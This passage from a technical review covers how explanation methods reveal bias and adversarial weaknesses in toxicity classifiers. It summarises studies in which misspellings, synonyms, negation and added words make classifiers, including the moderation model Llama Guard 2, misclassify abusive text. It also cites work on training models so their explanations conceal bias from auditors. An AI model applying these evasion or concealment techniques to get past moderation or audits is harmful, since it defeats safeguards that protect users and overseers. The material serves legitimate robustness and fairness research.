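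Wang and colleagues blame the poor results of the mean versions on the difficulty of getting the direction right. Unfairness has no direction in their formula, so a signed attribution is at a disadvantage if a word raises some scores and lowers others. However, signed occlusion did nearly as well as its absolute version, which suggests that cancellation between coordinates matters more.

Kernel SHAP came thirteenth of the fifteen methods tested on BERT, and joint last on Qwen3-4B. With roughly 1,000 predictions for each combination of group and class, chance alone would produce an average absolute correlation of about 0.025, so its result of 0.02 is no better than chance. This may be because it scored too few altered copies of each comment. Occlusion, which needs one copy per word, had a reported run time of 0.33 seconds per comment on BERT, while Kernel SHAP took only 0.14 seconds. Kernel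 SHAP therefore probably scored fewer copies than the comment had words, which is too few to determine a regression with one coefficient per word. The result counts against Kernel SHAP as people often run it, but doesn't show how it would do with thousands of copies.

The test also provides little evidence about LIME, which is a surrogate method like Kernel SHAP but should avoid this sampling problem because it uses 5,000 copies by default. Wang and colleagues mention an earlier study in which LIME showed that a biased sexism classifier relied on gendered words, but that study did not measure how well LIME separates fair predictions from unfair ones.

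Faithfulness did not predict success either. On BERT, the mean version of integrated gradients had more than twice the comprehensiveness of the L2 version but a lower fairness correlation. Occlusion with absolute values had the highest correlation and nearly the lowest comprehensiveness. Its comprehensiveness was low because ranking words by absolute value mixes those that support the prediction with those that oppose it, and masking both leaves the score much the same. Wang and colleagues point out two more general reasons for the mismatch. Faithfulness scores take all the words into account, not just the identity terms that the fairness correlation considers. They also depend on masking words, whereas unfairness depends on replacing them.

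An auditor can work with an incomplete list of identity terms. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues computed attributions only for a few pronouns, such as "he" and "her", but measured unfairness by swapping 222 words per gender. The fairness correlations hardly changed. But the method still requires a list of words and a substitute for each. It cannot reveal that a classifier penalizes texts containing "#HackAlert", because a hashtag has no natural counterpart.

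### People reading the explanations

Wang and colleagues also showed six annotators the explanations of 48 predictions and asked them to rate how much each prediction relied on racial bias. They then correlated these ratings with the measured unfairness.

| Explanation shown | Correlation with unfairness | Ease of interpretation (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, absolute value | 0.43 | 2.92 |
| Attention | 0.40 | 2.26 |
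| Occlusion, signed | 0.34 | 2.78 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.25 | 2.52 |
| Input × gradient, L2 | 0.12 | 3.18 |
| Input × gradient, mean | −0.08 | 2.44 |

The annotators found the L2 version of input × gradient the easiest to interpret, but it hardly helped them detect bias. Four of the six said explanations without a direction were more helpful. The study is too small to rank the methods reliably, but it suggests that an auditor should not choose an explanation because it is easy to read.

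Explanations may also be less convincing for comments about some groups. In *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*, Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026) measured plausibility by comparing attributions with the words that HateXplain's annotators had highlighted, and calculated the largest gap between groups. Making the predictions fairer did not eliminate this gap. Training that also targeted the explanations reduced it substantially, but modestly lowered classification performance when applied more strongly.

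### Flagging half of the predictions

A moderation team would probably use attributions to decide which predictions to review. Wang and colleagues ranked 4,000 Qwen3-4B predictions on comments about race by the L2 norm of the gradient at the identity term and flagged the top half. The average unfairness was 5.02 percentage points in the flagged half and 0.09 in the other half, so the flagged half contained about 98% of the total.

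They compared this with the judgments of two language models, Qwen3-4B itself and GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI. In one version, the judge had to say whether stereotypes or biases had influenced the answer. In the other, it had to name the five most influential words, and a prediction counted as biased if any of them was an identity term.

| Method | Predictions flagged | Average unfairness if flagged | Average unfairness if not flagged |
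|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, asked about bias | 86 | 0.07 | 2.59 |
| Qwen3-4B, names five words | 2,063 | 3.55 | 1.49 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, asked about bias | 399 | 4.42 | 2.35 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, names five words | 2,153 | 3.33 | 1.65 |
| Gradient, L2, top half | 2,000 | 5.02 | 0.09 |

When prompted about bias directly, Qwen3-4B flagged predictions that were fairer than average. GPT-OSS-120B did better, but the 399 predictions it flagged contained only about 17% of the total unfairness. Both models did worse when prompted for ten words instead of five. The comparison favours gradients in one respect, since they measure how a prediction responds to small changes in the input, which is close to what a swap measures. A language model prompted about stereotypes may reasonably use a different criterion for bias.

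The contrast between 5.02 and 0.09 is striking, but it may have less to do with identity terms than it seems. When a classifier computes its score f from an internal value z by the usual formula f = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), the gradient of the score is

∂f/∂x = f · (1 − f) · ∂z/∂x

The factor f · (1 − f) is 0.25 when the score is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when it is 0.99. The gradient is therefore small at every word of a comment that scores near 0 or 1. A swap also has little effect on such a comment, because a small change in z barely moves the score. Some of the separation may come from dividing uncertain predictions from confident ones. Flagging the 2,000 predictions with scores closest to 0.5 would show how much the identity term's gradient adds. The flags' correlation with unfairness within each group and class is a modest 0.19, which also suggests caution.

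Attributions are also often unnecessary in practice, because anyone who can locate the identity terms can usually swap them and measure the unfairness directly. For race, a swap takes one extra query per comment. Attributions are more useful where a swap would produce nonsense, for example in a comment about slavery or a particular mosque.

### Choosing the fairest of several models

Direct swaps were also better for choosing between models. Wang and colleagues trained seven versions of each BERT-type model, six with different methods of reducing bias, and prompted each language model in four ways. They ranked the versions by the average absolute attribution of identity terms on 200 to 500 validation comments, then compared this ranking with the versions' individual unfairness on test comments.

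Some explanation methods did well for one model and one type of bias, but none did so consistently. Ranking the versions by their measured unfairness on the same validation comments worked better and often took less time to compute. For the language models, it reproduced the test ranking perfectly, though this is limited evidence because four versions can be ordered in only 24 ways.

Wang and colleagues suggest that methods of reducing bias change the attributions, so attributions from different models are not on the same scale. Two classifiers might respond to swaps in the same way but have gradients of different sizes because one gives more extreme scores. This is less of a problem when comparing comments scored by the same model.

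Swapping group names also distinguishes newer models that have similar accuracy, without any explanation method. When Wang and Song tested four such models on HateCheck, changing only the group's name reversed the classification of 10.5% of the hateful templates for Hy4 Preview, 6.2% for DeepSeek, 2.2% for GLM and 0.9% for MiniMax.

### Averaging attributions to find suspicious words

When nobody has drawn up a list of words to swap, averages over many posts can suggest candidates. Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, did this for a BERT classifier trained on 24,353 posts from Gab. They used a method called sampling and occlusion (SOC), which works as follows:

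1. Take a word in a post and let a language model replace the few words on either side of it.
2. Score the new text with the word and with the word masked, and record the difference.
3. Repeat this with other replacements and average the differences.

As a formula, the attribution of a word w is

φ(w) = E[ s(x) − s(x without w) ]

where x is the post with its sampled neighbouring words and s is the classifier's internal score for "hate" minus its internal score for "not hate". Ordinary occlusion uses the original neighbours only. By averaging over many neighbours, SOC estimates what the word contributes regardless of the phrase it appears in.

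The 20 words with the highest average attributions included slurs, but also "jews", "islam", "homosexuality", "mexican" and "muslim". More surprisingly, they included "nihon", "niro" and "nitrous", which begin with the same two letters as a racial slur on the list. BERT breaks rarer words into pieces, so these words may share their first piece with the slur. This is a guess, and a rare word's average may come from a single post, but a developer could quickly test it by inserting the words into harmless posts. Such a fault would be hard to anticipate without local explanations.

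### Training a classifier to ignore the group's name

Liu and Avci observe that explanations can expose a problem without suggesting how to fix it. Their remedy was to include the attributions in the training objective, so that the classifier is penalised whenever an identity term gets a large one. Kennedy and colleagues did the same with SOC:

L = L_task + α · Σ φ(w)²

L_task is the usual training error, the sum runs over the identity terms in a post, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Liu and Avci used integrated gradients for φ and penalized its squared difference from a target of zero.

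In their tests, the penalty lowered the score of "I am gay" from 0.915 to 0.141, almost the same as the 0.144 for "I am straight". It also lowered the FPED, Dixon and colleagues' measure of unequal false positives, from 2.77 to 0.01 on template sentences. Replacing every identity term with the same placeholder reduced the FPED to zero because it made the template sentences identical. But the placeholder also lowered the F1 score on ordinary comments from 0.728 to 0.607, whereas the penalty raised it to 0.752. The penalty's main drawback was training time, which rose from 1 minute to 30, or to 6 with a coarser approximation of the integral.

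Kennedy and colleagues measured false alarms on 12,500 New York Times articles that contained identity terms, assuming that none of the articles was hate speech. In *Reproducibility Report* (Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick, 2021), an independent team repeated most of the experiments with the original code. The table gives both sets of results for the Gab data.

| Training method | F1 on Gab, original | F1 on Gab, repeated | Articles flagged, original | Articles flagged, repeated |
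|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, unchanged | 67.9 | 60.1 | 22.2% | 29.5% |
| Identity terms deleted | 63.4 | 57.8 | 10.2% | 15.7% |
| Occlusion penalty, α = 0.1 | 64.1 | 56.5 | 10.6% | 9.8% |
| SOC penalty, α = 0.1 | 69.5 | 64.2 | 16.8% | 25.4% |
| SOC penalty, α = 1 | 66.7 | – | 9.9% | – |

Deleting the identity terms reduced false alarms but made the classifier miss more hate speech. The SOC penalty avoided most of the additional misses in both sets of results. Kennedy and colleagues attribute its success to the averaging step. The penalty discourages the classifier from raising the score for "Muslim" in general, but still lets it respond to the word within a hateful phrase.

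The repeated experiments were less favourable on a second dataset, from the white supremacist forum Stormfront. The SOC penalty with α = 1 slightly increased the share of articles flagged, from 8.1% to 9.1%, whereas the original experiments had found a fall from 7.7% to 4.6%. Purohit and colleagues nevertheless count the claimed improvement on this dataset as reproduced. Their results varied too much between runs to show whether the penalty helps here.

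Wang and colleagues tried the idea with more explanation methods. They left out Kernel SHAP because its attributions are hard to differentiate, which training requires. For BERT and race, a penalty on integrated gradients with the L2 norm had these effects, with the strength of the penalty chosen separately for each measure:

| Measure (percentage points) | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
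| Average individual unfairness | 3.64 | 2.90 |
| Gap between groups in missed toxicity | 8.85 | 3.42 |
| Gap between groups in false positives | 1.04 | 3.67 |

Accuracy fell by about one point. Across models and datasets, the most consistent benefit was a smaller gap in missed toxicity. For this model, the gap in false positives grew, so a team that mainly wants to avoid false positives should measure that gap separately.

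Counterfactual data augmentation, which means training on copies of the comments with the groups swapped, was a strong alternative. For race, it reduced BERT's individual unfairness to about 0.55, compared with 1.47 for the better of two penalties on input × gradient. The two together reduced it to 0.001. But augmentation alone increased the gap in false positives from 0.5 to 5.9 points. This can happen because comments about different groups also differ in their other words, so a classifier that ignores the group's name can still make more mistakes about one group than another.

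### Does the penalty remove the bias or hide it?

A classifier trained to have low attributions might learn to produce them without becoming fairer. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which researchers deliberately trained models so that explanations would not reveal their use of sensitive features. If penalizing attributions had the same effect, an auditor who looked only at the attributions would wrongly conclude that the classifier had become fairer.

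The fall in individual unfairness is strong evidence that training changed more than the models' explanations. Individual unfairness is measured by swapping groups and comparing scores, so a classifier cannot reduce it by changing its explanations alone.

Wang and colleagues also repeated their bias detection test on BERT models they had trained with various penalties to reduce racial bias. Occlusion and most L2 methods still identified the remaining unfair predictions about as well as before. Attention did much worse, especially in models trained with a penalty on attention, and integrated gradients did worse after training with gradient-based penalties. It is therefore safer to audit such a model with a method that played no part in its training. These models were trained to be fair, so the test does not show how well the methods would work if a developer set out to deceive auditors.

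The classifier could also stop responding to "Muslim" but respond more strongly to "mosque". Swapping "Muslim" for "Christian" would not reveal this change because "mosque" stays in place, and neither would the attribution for "Muslim". The ranking of words before and after Kennedy and colleagues' training is somewhat reassuring. "Mosques" and "muhammad", which were not among the 25 penalised terms, fell by 260 and 635 places, while "nitrous" fell by 597.

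Other words took their place in the ranking. Some, such as "traitor" and "poisoned", fit the aim of making the classifier respond to hostile language. But "alive" rose by 1,013 places and "stayed" by 5,606, which put both among the 20 words with the highest attributions. A developer who uses such a penalty should therefore re-examine the whole ranking after training and use other posts to test any harmless words that have moved near the top.

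## How much do edited words change the score, and do explanations single out those words?

Changing one or two words is often enough to reverse a toxicity classifier's decision. Automated searches on unprotected classifiers have found such a change for between a third and nearly all of the comments tested. Training on edited comments prevents many of these errors, but how many varies a lot between datasets. Editing a word with a high attribution often changes the score, because a score that depends heavily on one word tends to fall when the classifier no longer recognises that word. This has been measured mainly on reviews and news articles. An explanation of the original comment does little to predict the effect of negation or added words.

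### Four kinds of edit

Robustness studies mostly measure four kinds of edit:

- Spelling edits drop, add, swap or replace characters.
- Synonym edits replace a word with another of similar meaning.
- Negation puts "not" in front of an insult.
- Additions leave the comment as it is and put harmless words next to it.

The score should fall when a comment is negated, because negation changes what the comment means. It should stay the same after the other edits, which leave the comment as abusive as before.

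Spelling matters because most current classifiers read subword tokens. The tokeniser has a fixed vocabulary of common words and word pieces, and it builds all other words from the pieces. "Idiot" might be a single token that occurred in thousands of toxic training comments. The typo "idoit" might become "id" and "oit", which occurred mainly in unrelated words. Unless the training data also contained the typo, the classifier has to rely on the rest of the comment. A model that reads bytes, like the version of Perspective that Lees and colleagues describe, still receives the unchanged letters in order, but it too must learn from examples that the two spellings represent the same word.

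The other edits work because of gaps in the training data. A rare synonym may hardly appear there. Negated insults are also rare, so the classifier has few examples from which to learn how "not" changes their meaning. Friendly words appear mostly in harmless comments, so adding one can lower the score of an abusive comment.

Even random edits can make a classifier perform worse. *Multiclass Hate Speech Detection with RoBERTa-OTA* (2026) reports that, on 3,000 tweets, randomly deleting 15% of the characters lowered a RoBERTa classifier's F1 score from 97.5% to 76.2%. The paper's model, which adds a graph network to RoBERTa, fell from 98.5% to 79.6%. Character noise lowered the scores more than deleting up to 30% of the words. However, deleting 15% of the characters alters more than half of all five-letter words, far more than a typical careless writer would.

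### Negated insults

Research from 2017 reported that misspelled and negated insults could mislead Perspective. Alexiou and Mertoguno (2026), in *Not-in-Perspective*, found little improvement. They took toxic comments from Jigsaw's competition data and added "not" before the words that contributed most to the toxicity, which they identified with a profanity filter and Perspective's scores. This gave them 382 comments from the public test set and 418 from the private one. They counted a score below 0.5 as correct, and by this standard Perspective was right on about 0.3% of the comments, roughly one in each set.

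Their remedy is a wrapper, a program that processes the comment before and after the classifier scores it and leaves the classifier itself unchanged. The version with the simplest weights works as follows:

1. Expand contractions, so that "weren't" becomes "were not".
2. Use a grammatical tagger to find the words that each "not" applies to, and cut the comment into negated and other segments.
3. Score each segment separately.
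4. If a negated segment scores above 0.5, replace its score t with 1 − t.
5. Average the segment scores, weighting each by its share of the comment's words.

One of Alexiou and Mertoguno's examples is a 21-word comment about climate change that ends "you are not an idiot". Perspective scores it 0.80. The wrapper cuts it into segments of 7, 2, 9 and 3 words, which score 0.068, 0.034, 0.12 and 0.932. It then changes the score of the last segment, "not an idiot", to 0.068, which makes the weighted average about 0.09. Alexiou and Mertoguno report 0.107, perhaps because they counted the words differently.

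| Method | Correct, public set | Correct, private set |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective alone | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Reversed scores, added up without weights | 58% | 59% |
| Reversed scores, weighted by length | 82% | 87% |
| Reversed scores, weights estimated with extra queries | 84% | 86% |
| Negated words replaced with antonyms (two versions) | 37–42% | 40% |

The antonym versions did worse partly because many swear words have no antonym. They also become slow, because five antonyms for each of three negated words produce 125 new comments to score.

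The gain is large, but the test favours the wrapper because Alexiou and Mertoguno treat every negated comment as harmless, including one that they say still contained many highly toxic words after the edit. Some of the decisions counted as Perspective's errors were therefore probably correct.

Weighting by length also lowers scores regardless of negation. In the climate example, the average would be only 0.21 even if the wrapper left "not an idiot" at 0.932. The same weighting can lower the score of a real insult. Perspective gave 0.952 to the original comment, which ended "you are an idiot". That comment also contained a harmless "not" earlier on, so the wrapper would presumably still cut it into segments. If its last eleven words scored 0.95, the weighted average would be 0.55, below the usual threshold of 0.7. Alexiou and Mertoguno report no results on a large set of ordinary comments,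 so it is unclear how much abuse the wrapper would let through.

### What adversarial training recovers

Adversarial training adds edited comments to the training data with their original labels. Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor*, tested it on classifiers trained on the Jigsaw comments and on the 24,783 tweets that Sap and colleagues had examined. An automated search looked for spelling and synonym edits that made the classifier classify a toxic comment as harmless. The success rate is the share of toxic comments for which the search found such edits.

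| Classifier | Success rate before | Success rate after | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw, toxic or not | 99.3% | 60.3% | 0.823 | 0.823 |
| Jigsaw, several labels | 98.8% | 71.7% | 0.587 | 0.594 |
| Tweets | 72.2% | 11.2% | 0.730 | 0.738 |
| Tweets, trained on five other kinds of search | 72.2% | 6.1% | 0.730 | 0.685 |

Adversarial training worked well on the tweets, but the search still succeeded for most of the Jigsaw comments. It did become harder, and successful edits on the first Jigsaw classifier changed 13% of a comment's words on average, up from 7%. The first three classifiers lost no accuracy on ordinary text. The fourth, which was tested on edits from a search it had not trained on, missed more toxic tweets than before. This test of unfamiliar edits is also weaker than it seems, because the five other searches used misspellings and synonyms too.

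In one example, a three-word insult scored 0.93, and replacing its noun with a synonym lowered the score to less than 0.001. After adversarial training, the edited version scored 0.87.

The success rates probably overstate the problem, because automatic checks for similar meaning are unreliable. In one published example, "lousy" replaces a swear word, so a classifier that lowers its score is arguably right. Bespalov and colleagues also point out that some synonyms in their examples made the text non-toxic.

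### Newer classifiers and defences

Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, replaced words using full access to the models. After the edits, four BERT and RoBERTa classifiers misclassified between 33% and 69% of the test texts, and Llama Guard 2, a language model built for moderation, misclassified 80.5%. Edits designed for BERT or RoBERTa, however, misled Llama Guard 2 in at most 15% of cases.

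Most of these errors on the Jigsaw data were false alarms. Only 583 of the 7,400 test comments were toxic, yet the edits caused BERT to make 5,026 errors, so at least 4,443 of them must have been harmless comments that BERT flagged. Small changes in wording can therefore lead a classifier to flag harmless comments as well as miss abusive ones.

Furniturewala and Zubiaga compared three defences. The first is adversarial training on small changes to the words' numerical representations. The second adds edited texts to the training data. The third needs no retraining and switches off the two attention heads that contributed most to the errors. Attention heads are components that control how words influence one another. The table gives accuracy on edited texts, with accuracy on ordinary texts in brackets.

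| Classifier and data | Small changes | Edited texts added | Two heads off |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | 43% (95%) | 66% (89%) | 66% (95%) |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 69% (95%) | 59% (84%) | 73% (94%) |
| BERT, ToxiGen | 35% (83%) | 45% (83%) | 29% (81%) |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 39% (87%) | 59% (86%) | 30% (86%) |

Without a defence, accuracy on the edited texts was close to zero only because the researchers kept just the edits that had already fooled the classifier. The results for small changes come from the best round of training. One round later, RoBERTa's accuracy on edited Jigsaw texts fell from 69% to 12%.

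The low share of toxic comments in Jigsaw makes switching off attention heads look like the best defence. These heads help the classifier detect toxicity. Without them it flags fewer comments, which is usually right when more than 90% of the comments are harmless. When Furniturewala and Zubiaga raised the toxic share to 90%, switching off the two heads lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on unedited comments by 37 percentage points. A site that needs to catch abuse would be better off with one of the other defences.

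### Why attributions should mark sensitive words

As with identity terms, the substitution effect is the difference between two deletion effects:

S = D(old word) − D(new word)

If the classifier doesn't recognise the new spelling, D(new word) is close to zero and S is close to D(old word), so the edit changes the score about as much as deleting the word would. Misspelling a word with a deletion effect of 0.55 can lower a comment's score from 0.90 to 0.35, while misspelling "the" will usually change nothing. If the classifier has learned the new spelling, the two deletion effects are similar and S is close to zero, even if the original word has a high attribution. Editing a word with a high attribution could therefore change the score, but whether it does depends on the replacement.

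This reasoning doesn't apply to added words, because an explanation of the original comment gives no attribution to a word that isn't in it. It doesn't apply to negation either, since adding "not" leaves the insult in place. Alexiou and Mertoguno put "not" before the words that contributed most to Perspective's scores, and almost every comment stayed above 0.5. Replacing a word with a low attribution can also change the score substantially, because some replacements have a strong effect of their own.

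*NoisyHate* (2023) is a benchmark of toxic comments containing misspellings that social media users had written. To decide which words to misspell, *NoisyHate* trained a BERT classifier and estimated each word's importance to it. This is a sensible way to make a difficult test, but it assumes that editing the important words changes the score most.

In *NaturalAdversaries*, Gabriel, Palangi and Choi (2022) tested a hate speech classifier on sentences that GPT-2 wrote around influential words identified by LIME or integrated gradients, aiming for the opposite label. The classifier got 30% of the LIME-based sentences wrong and 21% of those based on integrated gradients. Training on 150 of the sentences raised its F1 on HateCheck from 55.0 to 55.9 and 56.7 respectively. These gains are small, and ordinary word substitutions raised F1 to between 55.6 and 55.9. Without a comparison to sentences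 built around random words, it is hard to tell whether the attributions helped.

### Top-ranked words against random words

*On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP* (Yin, Shi and colleagues, 2021) did include random words. The researchers ranked the words in each text by attribution, then searched for the least noise that changed the prediction when added to the numerical representations of the top-ranked words. If an explanation has found the sensitive words, less noise should be enough. They used 200 texts from each of three datasets and combined the results for different numbers of words. The table shows the noise needed for BERT and, for comparison, how far the score for film reviews fell when the researchers removed the top-ranked words.

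| Ranking | Noise, film reviews | Noise, Yelp reviews | Noise, news | Fall after removal, film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.853 | 1.641 | 1.790 | 0.202 |
| LIME | 0.626 | 1.260 | 1.178 | 0.562 |
| Occlusion | 0.655 | 1.135 | 1.330 | 0.498 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.711 | 1.350 | 1.251 | 0.420 |
| Gradient, L2 | 0.546 | 1.034 | 1.041 | 0.371 |

All four methods did better than chance. The words that LIME ranked highest needed 23–34% less noise than random words, and the words that the gradient ranked highest needed 36–42% less. LIME's advantage shrank to 12–19% on an older recurrent network.

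Different methods did best on the two tests. LIME was best at finding words whose removal lowers the score, which it estimates directly by altering copies of the text, but the plain gradient was better at finding words where a small change matters. Part of the gradient's lead may come from the test itself, because the search for the smallest noise also follows gradients. The noise also only approximates an edit, since the altered numbers may not correspond to any real word or spelling.

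*Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021) made a similar comparison on the same tweets as Bespalov and colleagues. After excluding words from a hate speech lexicon, the researchers found that the tokens with the highest attributions in misclassified tweets included the full stop, the colon and "&". Masking these tokens reversed substantially more predictions than masking a random token. This supports the link between a token's attribution and its effect on predictions in toxicity data, even for unexpected tokens, but masking is closer to deletion than to a misspelling or a synonym.

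A closer test would misspell the top-ranked word and a random word in each comment in the same way, then compare how much the score changes. The two words should be similar in length and frequency, because a typo may affect a short, common word less than a long, rare one.

### Comparing explanations before and after an edit

Once someone has found an edit that misleads the classifier, a second explanation can show where the classifier fails. In an invented example, a classifier gives "My boss is a useless idiot" a score of 0.90, but 0.37 when "idiot" is misspelled as "idoit". Removing the last word gives a score of 0.35. Removing "useless" instead gives 0.80 with the correct spelling and 0.08 with the typo. Removing both words gives 0.08, the same score as an empty text, and the other words have no effect.

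| Word | Deletion effect before | Deletion effect after | Shapley value before | Shapley value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| idiot / idoit | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.635 | 0.010 |
| useless | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.185 | 0.280 |
| Sum | | | 0.820 | 0.290 |

The misspelled insult means the same to a reader, but its attribution has almost disappeared. The classifier has failed to recognise the new spelling. A developer could add misspelled insults to the training data or correct the spelling before scoring.

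The attribution of "useless" has risen even though the word itself didn't change. "Useless" can add little when "idiot" already pushes the score close to its maximum, but it provides most of the remaining evidence once the classifier misses the insult. A developer who saw only the second explanation might conclude that the classifier overreacts to "useless".

Shapley values make the comparison easier because their changes add up to the change in the score. Here, the value for the last word changes by −0.625 and the value for "useless" by +0.095, which add up to the 0.53 fall in the score.

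Other edits leave different traces. The next table uses the same comment and more invented scores.

| Edit | New score | Deletion effect of the insult | Deletion effect of the added word | Where the failure lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelled insult | 0.37 | 0.02 | none added | the classifier misses the new spelling |
| Friendly word added | 0.62 | 0.47 | −0.28 | the friendly word lowers the score too much |
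| "not" added | 0.86 | 0.52 | −0.04 | "not" lowers the score too little |

These failures call for different repairs. Teaching the classifier more spellings would do nothing about the friendly word or the missing effect of "not".

*Analyzing the Impact of Adversarial Examples on Explainable Machine Learning* (Devabhakthini, Parida and colleagues, 2023) compares LIME explanations of one film review before and after an edit, for three models. Before the edit, the models put the probability that the review was positive at 0.91 to 1.00, and LIME credited mainly "clever" and "pulls". After the edit, the probabilities were between 0.04 and 0.39, and LIME ranked the words differently. This one-sentence example illustrates the method but doesn't show how often it finds the cause of a score change.

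When explaining the edited text, LIME may split a disguised word into pieces, as it does with "id!ot", so the pieces' attributions need to be added together before they are compared with the original word's. Sinha, Chen and colleagues (2021) found in *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing* that attributions can shift even when an edit leaves the prediction unchanged, so small differences between the two explanations mean little.

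## When does an explanation hide a word's influence?

LIME and Kernel SHAP usually explain a comment using only copies with words removed, so their attributions can't show how the classifier would score a misspelling, a synonym or an added word. Single deletions can also hide an insult's influence when a second insult keeps the score high. Other distortions come from copies that look nothing like real comments, from random sampling, and from some methods' bias toward certain positions or kinds of words. Attributions still help to decide which words to test, but confirming how the classifier responds to an edit requires scoring the edited comment.

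### Two classifiers with the same explanation

Suppose classifiers A and B both give "you absolute idiot" and its seven shortened copies the scores from the earlier three-word example. They differ only in how they score a version with a typo.

| Text | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| you absolute idiot | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| you idiot | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| absolute idiot | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| idiot | 0.85 | 0.85 |
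| the four copies without "idiot" | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| you absolute idoit | 0.90 | 0.20 |

Kernel SHAP gives "idiot" an attribution of 0.85 for both classifiers, A and B. LIME also gives the same coefficients for both if it draws the same random copies. Neither method tests the text with "idoit", so each gets identical scores from the two classifiers. Yet misspelling the insult lowers A's score by 0.05 and B's by 0.75.

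Drawing more shortened copies would not help, because none of them contains a new misspelling, a synonym, or an added word such as "not". The same is true if the method replaces words with a fixed placeholder instead of deleting them.

A deletion-based explanation cannot show that a classifier is robust to edits, because the classifier may fail to recognise a misspelled word whether the original word's attribution is high or low.

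Pairs like A and B are realistic, because adversarial training aims to turn a classifier like B into one like A, and Bespalov and colleagues did this with some success. Such training probably changes the scores of some shortened copies, but if the scores before and after are close, the attributions will be close too.

The argument shows that misleading pairs are possible, but not that they are common, so deletion-based explanations may still be informative in practice. Mardaoui and Garreau showed that, for a linear classifier with TF-IDF input, LIME recovers each word's contribution up to a constant factor. That classifier ignores any misspelling that isn't in its vocabulary, so such a misspelling has the same effect as deleting the word. Neither result is guaranteed for neural classifiers, but Yin and colleagues found that the words LIME ranked highest were more sensitive to small changes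 than random words.

### Would another attribution method avoid the problem?

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a similar result for all methods that are complete and linear, which include SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a set of baseline inputs, a property Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. A method is linear if, for a model that adds up separate functions of its features, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

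A model with a single feature x shows why completeness causes trouble. The attribution must equal

f(x) − E[f(X)]

where X is a random baseline input. This number compares the output at x with outputs elsewhere, but doesn't show whether the output would rise or fall if x increased slightly. Two models with the same output at x and the same baseline average get the same attribution, even if one is rising at x and the other is falling.

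The theorem extends this to any number of features. For any input, feature, attribution value and behaviour near that input, a sufficiently flexible class of models contains a model with both that attribution and that behaviour. If a user relies on attributions to decide whether a model is sensitive to a feature, then in the worst case the chances of recognising a sensitive model and of recognising an insensitive one add up to at most 1, which is no better than flipping a coin.

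The theorem does not cover LIME, whose attributions need not add up to any particular total. It also assumes that features vary over a range, as income does. Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof could be adapted to discrete features with more than a few possible values. The adapted proof would apply to a position in a comment that can hold any of thousands of words, but not to a feature that records only whether a word is present.

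The worst case may not be typical, so they also ran experiments on eight standard datasets of tables and images. For each dataset, they trained ten neural networks and explained their outputs on 20 examples. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing when used to tell whether raising a feature would raise the output, or whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Plain gradients and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but on images every method was comparable to guessing. None of the datasets contained text, so the size of the problem for toxicity classifiers is unknown.

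Bilodeau and colleagues recommend specifying the change of interest and querying the model directly. For one misspelled insult, this takes one query.

A surrogate can also estimate the effects of edits if it is fitted to edited copies. Under the "no free lunch" theorem in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, an explanation fitted to one neighbourhood of altered inputs will perform badly on some other neighbourhood. Shortened copies and copies with misspelled words are different neighbourhoods. A developer worried about typos could misspell random words instead of deleting them and fit the same regression. The coefficient of "idiot" would then estimate the average effect of misspelling it, and would differ between A and B.

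### Two insults in one comment

Removing one word at a time can mislead even a developer who only cares about deletions. Suppose a classifier gives "What a moron, what an idiot" a score of 0.95. It gives any shortened copy 0.95 if at least one insult remains and 0.05 if neither does. Removing either insult alone doesn't change the score because the other is still there. Both deletion effects are therefore 0, although removing both words would lower the score by 0.90.

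Each insult has a Shapley value of 0.45 because "moron" raises the score by 0.90 in the half of the possible orders where it enters before "idiot", and adds nothing in the other half. A linear regression that weights all copies equally also gives each insult 0.45, but it fits the scores poorly.

| Insults kept | Classifier | Equal-weight regression | Kernel SHAP's surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.05 | 0.275 | 0.05 |
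| one | 0.95 | 0.725 | 0.50 |
| both | 0.95 | 1.175 | 0.95 |

The regression predicts 1.175 for the full comment, which isn't a possible score. Kernel SHAP's surrogate is exact for the full comment and for copies with no insult, but its prediction is 0.45 too low when one insult remains.

These numbers answer different questions:

- The deletion effect of 0 answers whether the commenter could get the comment through by removing only that word. They could not.
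- The Shapley value of 0.45 divides the rise from 0.05 to 0.95 between the two insults. A moderator who wants to see the offensive words highlighted would find this more useful.
- The regression coefficient of 0.45 is the average of what the insult adds without the other one (0.90) and with it (0).
- The regression's prediction of 1.175 answers whether a weighted sum describes the classifier well. It does not.

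Here the deletion effect also predicts the effect of a typo better than the attribution does. If the classifier doesn't recognise "idoit", the score stays at 0.95 because of "moron", whereas an attribution of 0.45 suggests it would fall. Misspelling both insults could lower the score by the full 0.90, which neither word's deletion effect would predict.

This problem is called saturation in neural networks. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) illustrates it with a small network whose output stops rising once its two inputs add up to 1. When both inputs are 1, setting either one to 0 doesn't change the output. The gradient is also zero, so occlusion and plain gradients both give each input a score of 0, as if neither mattered. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero would give each input 0.5, because the output rises during the first half of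 the path.

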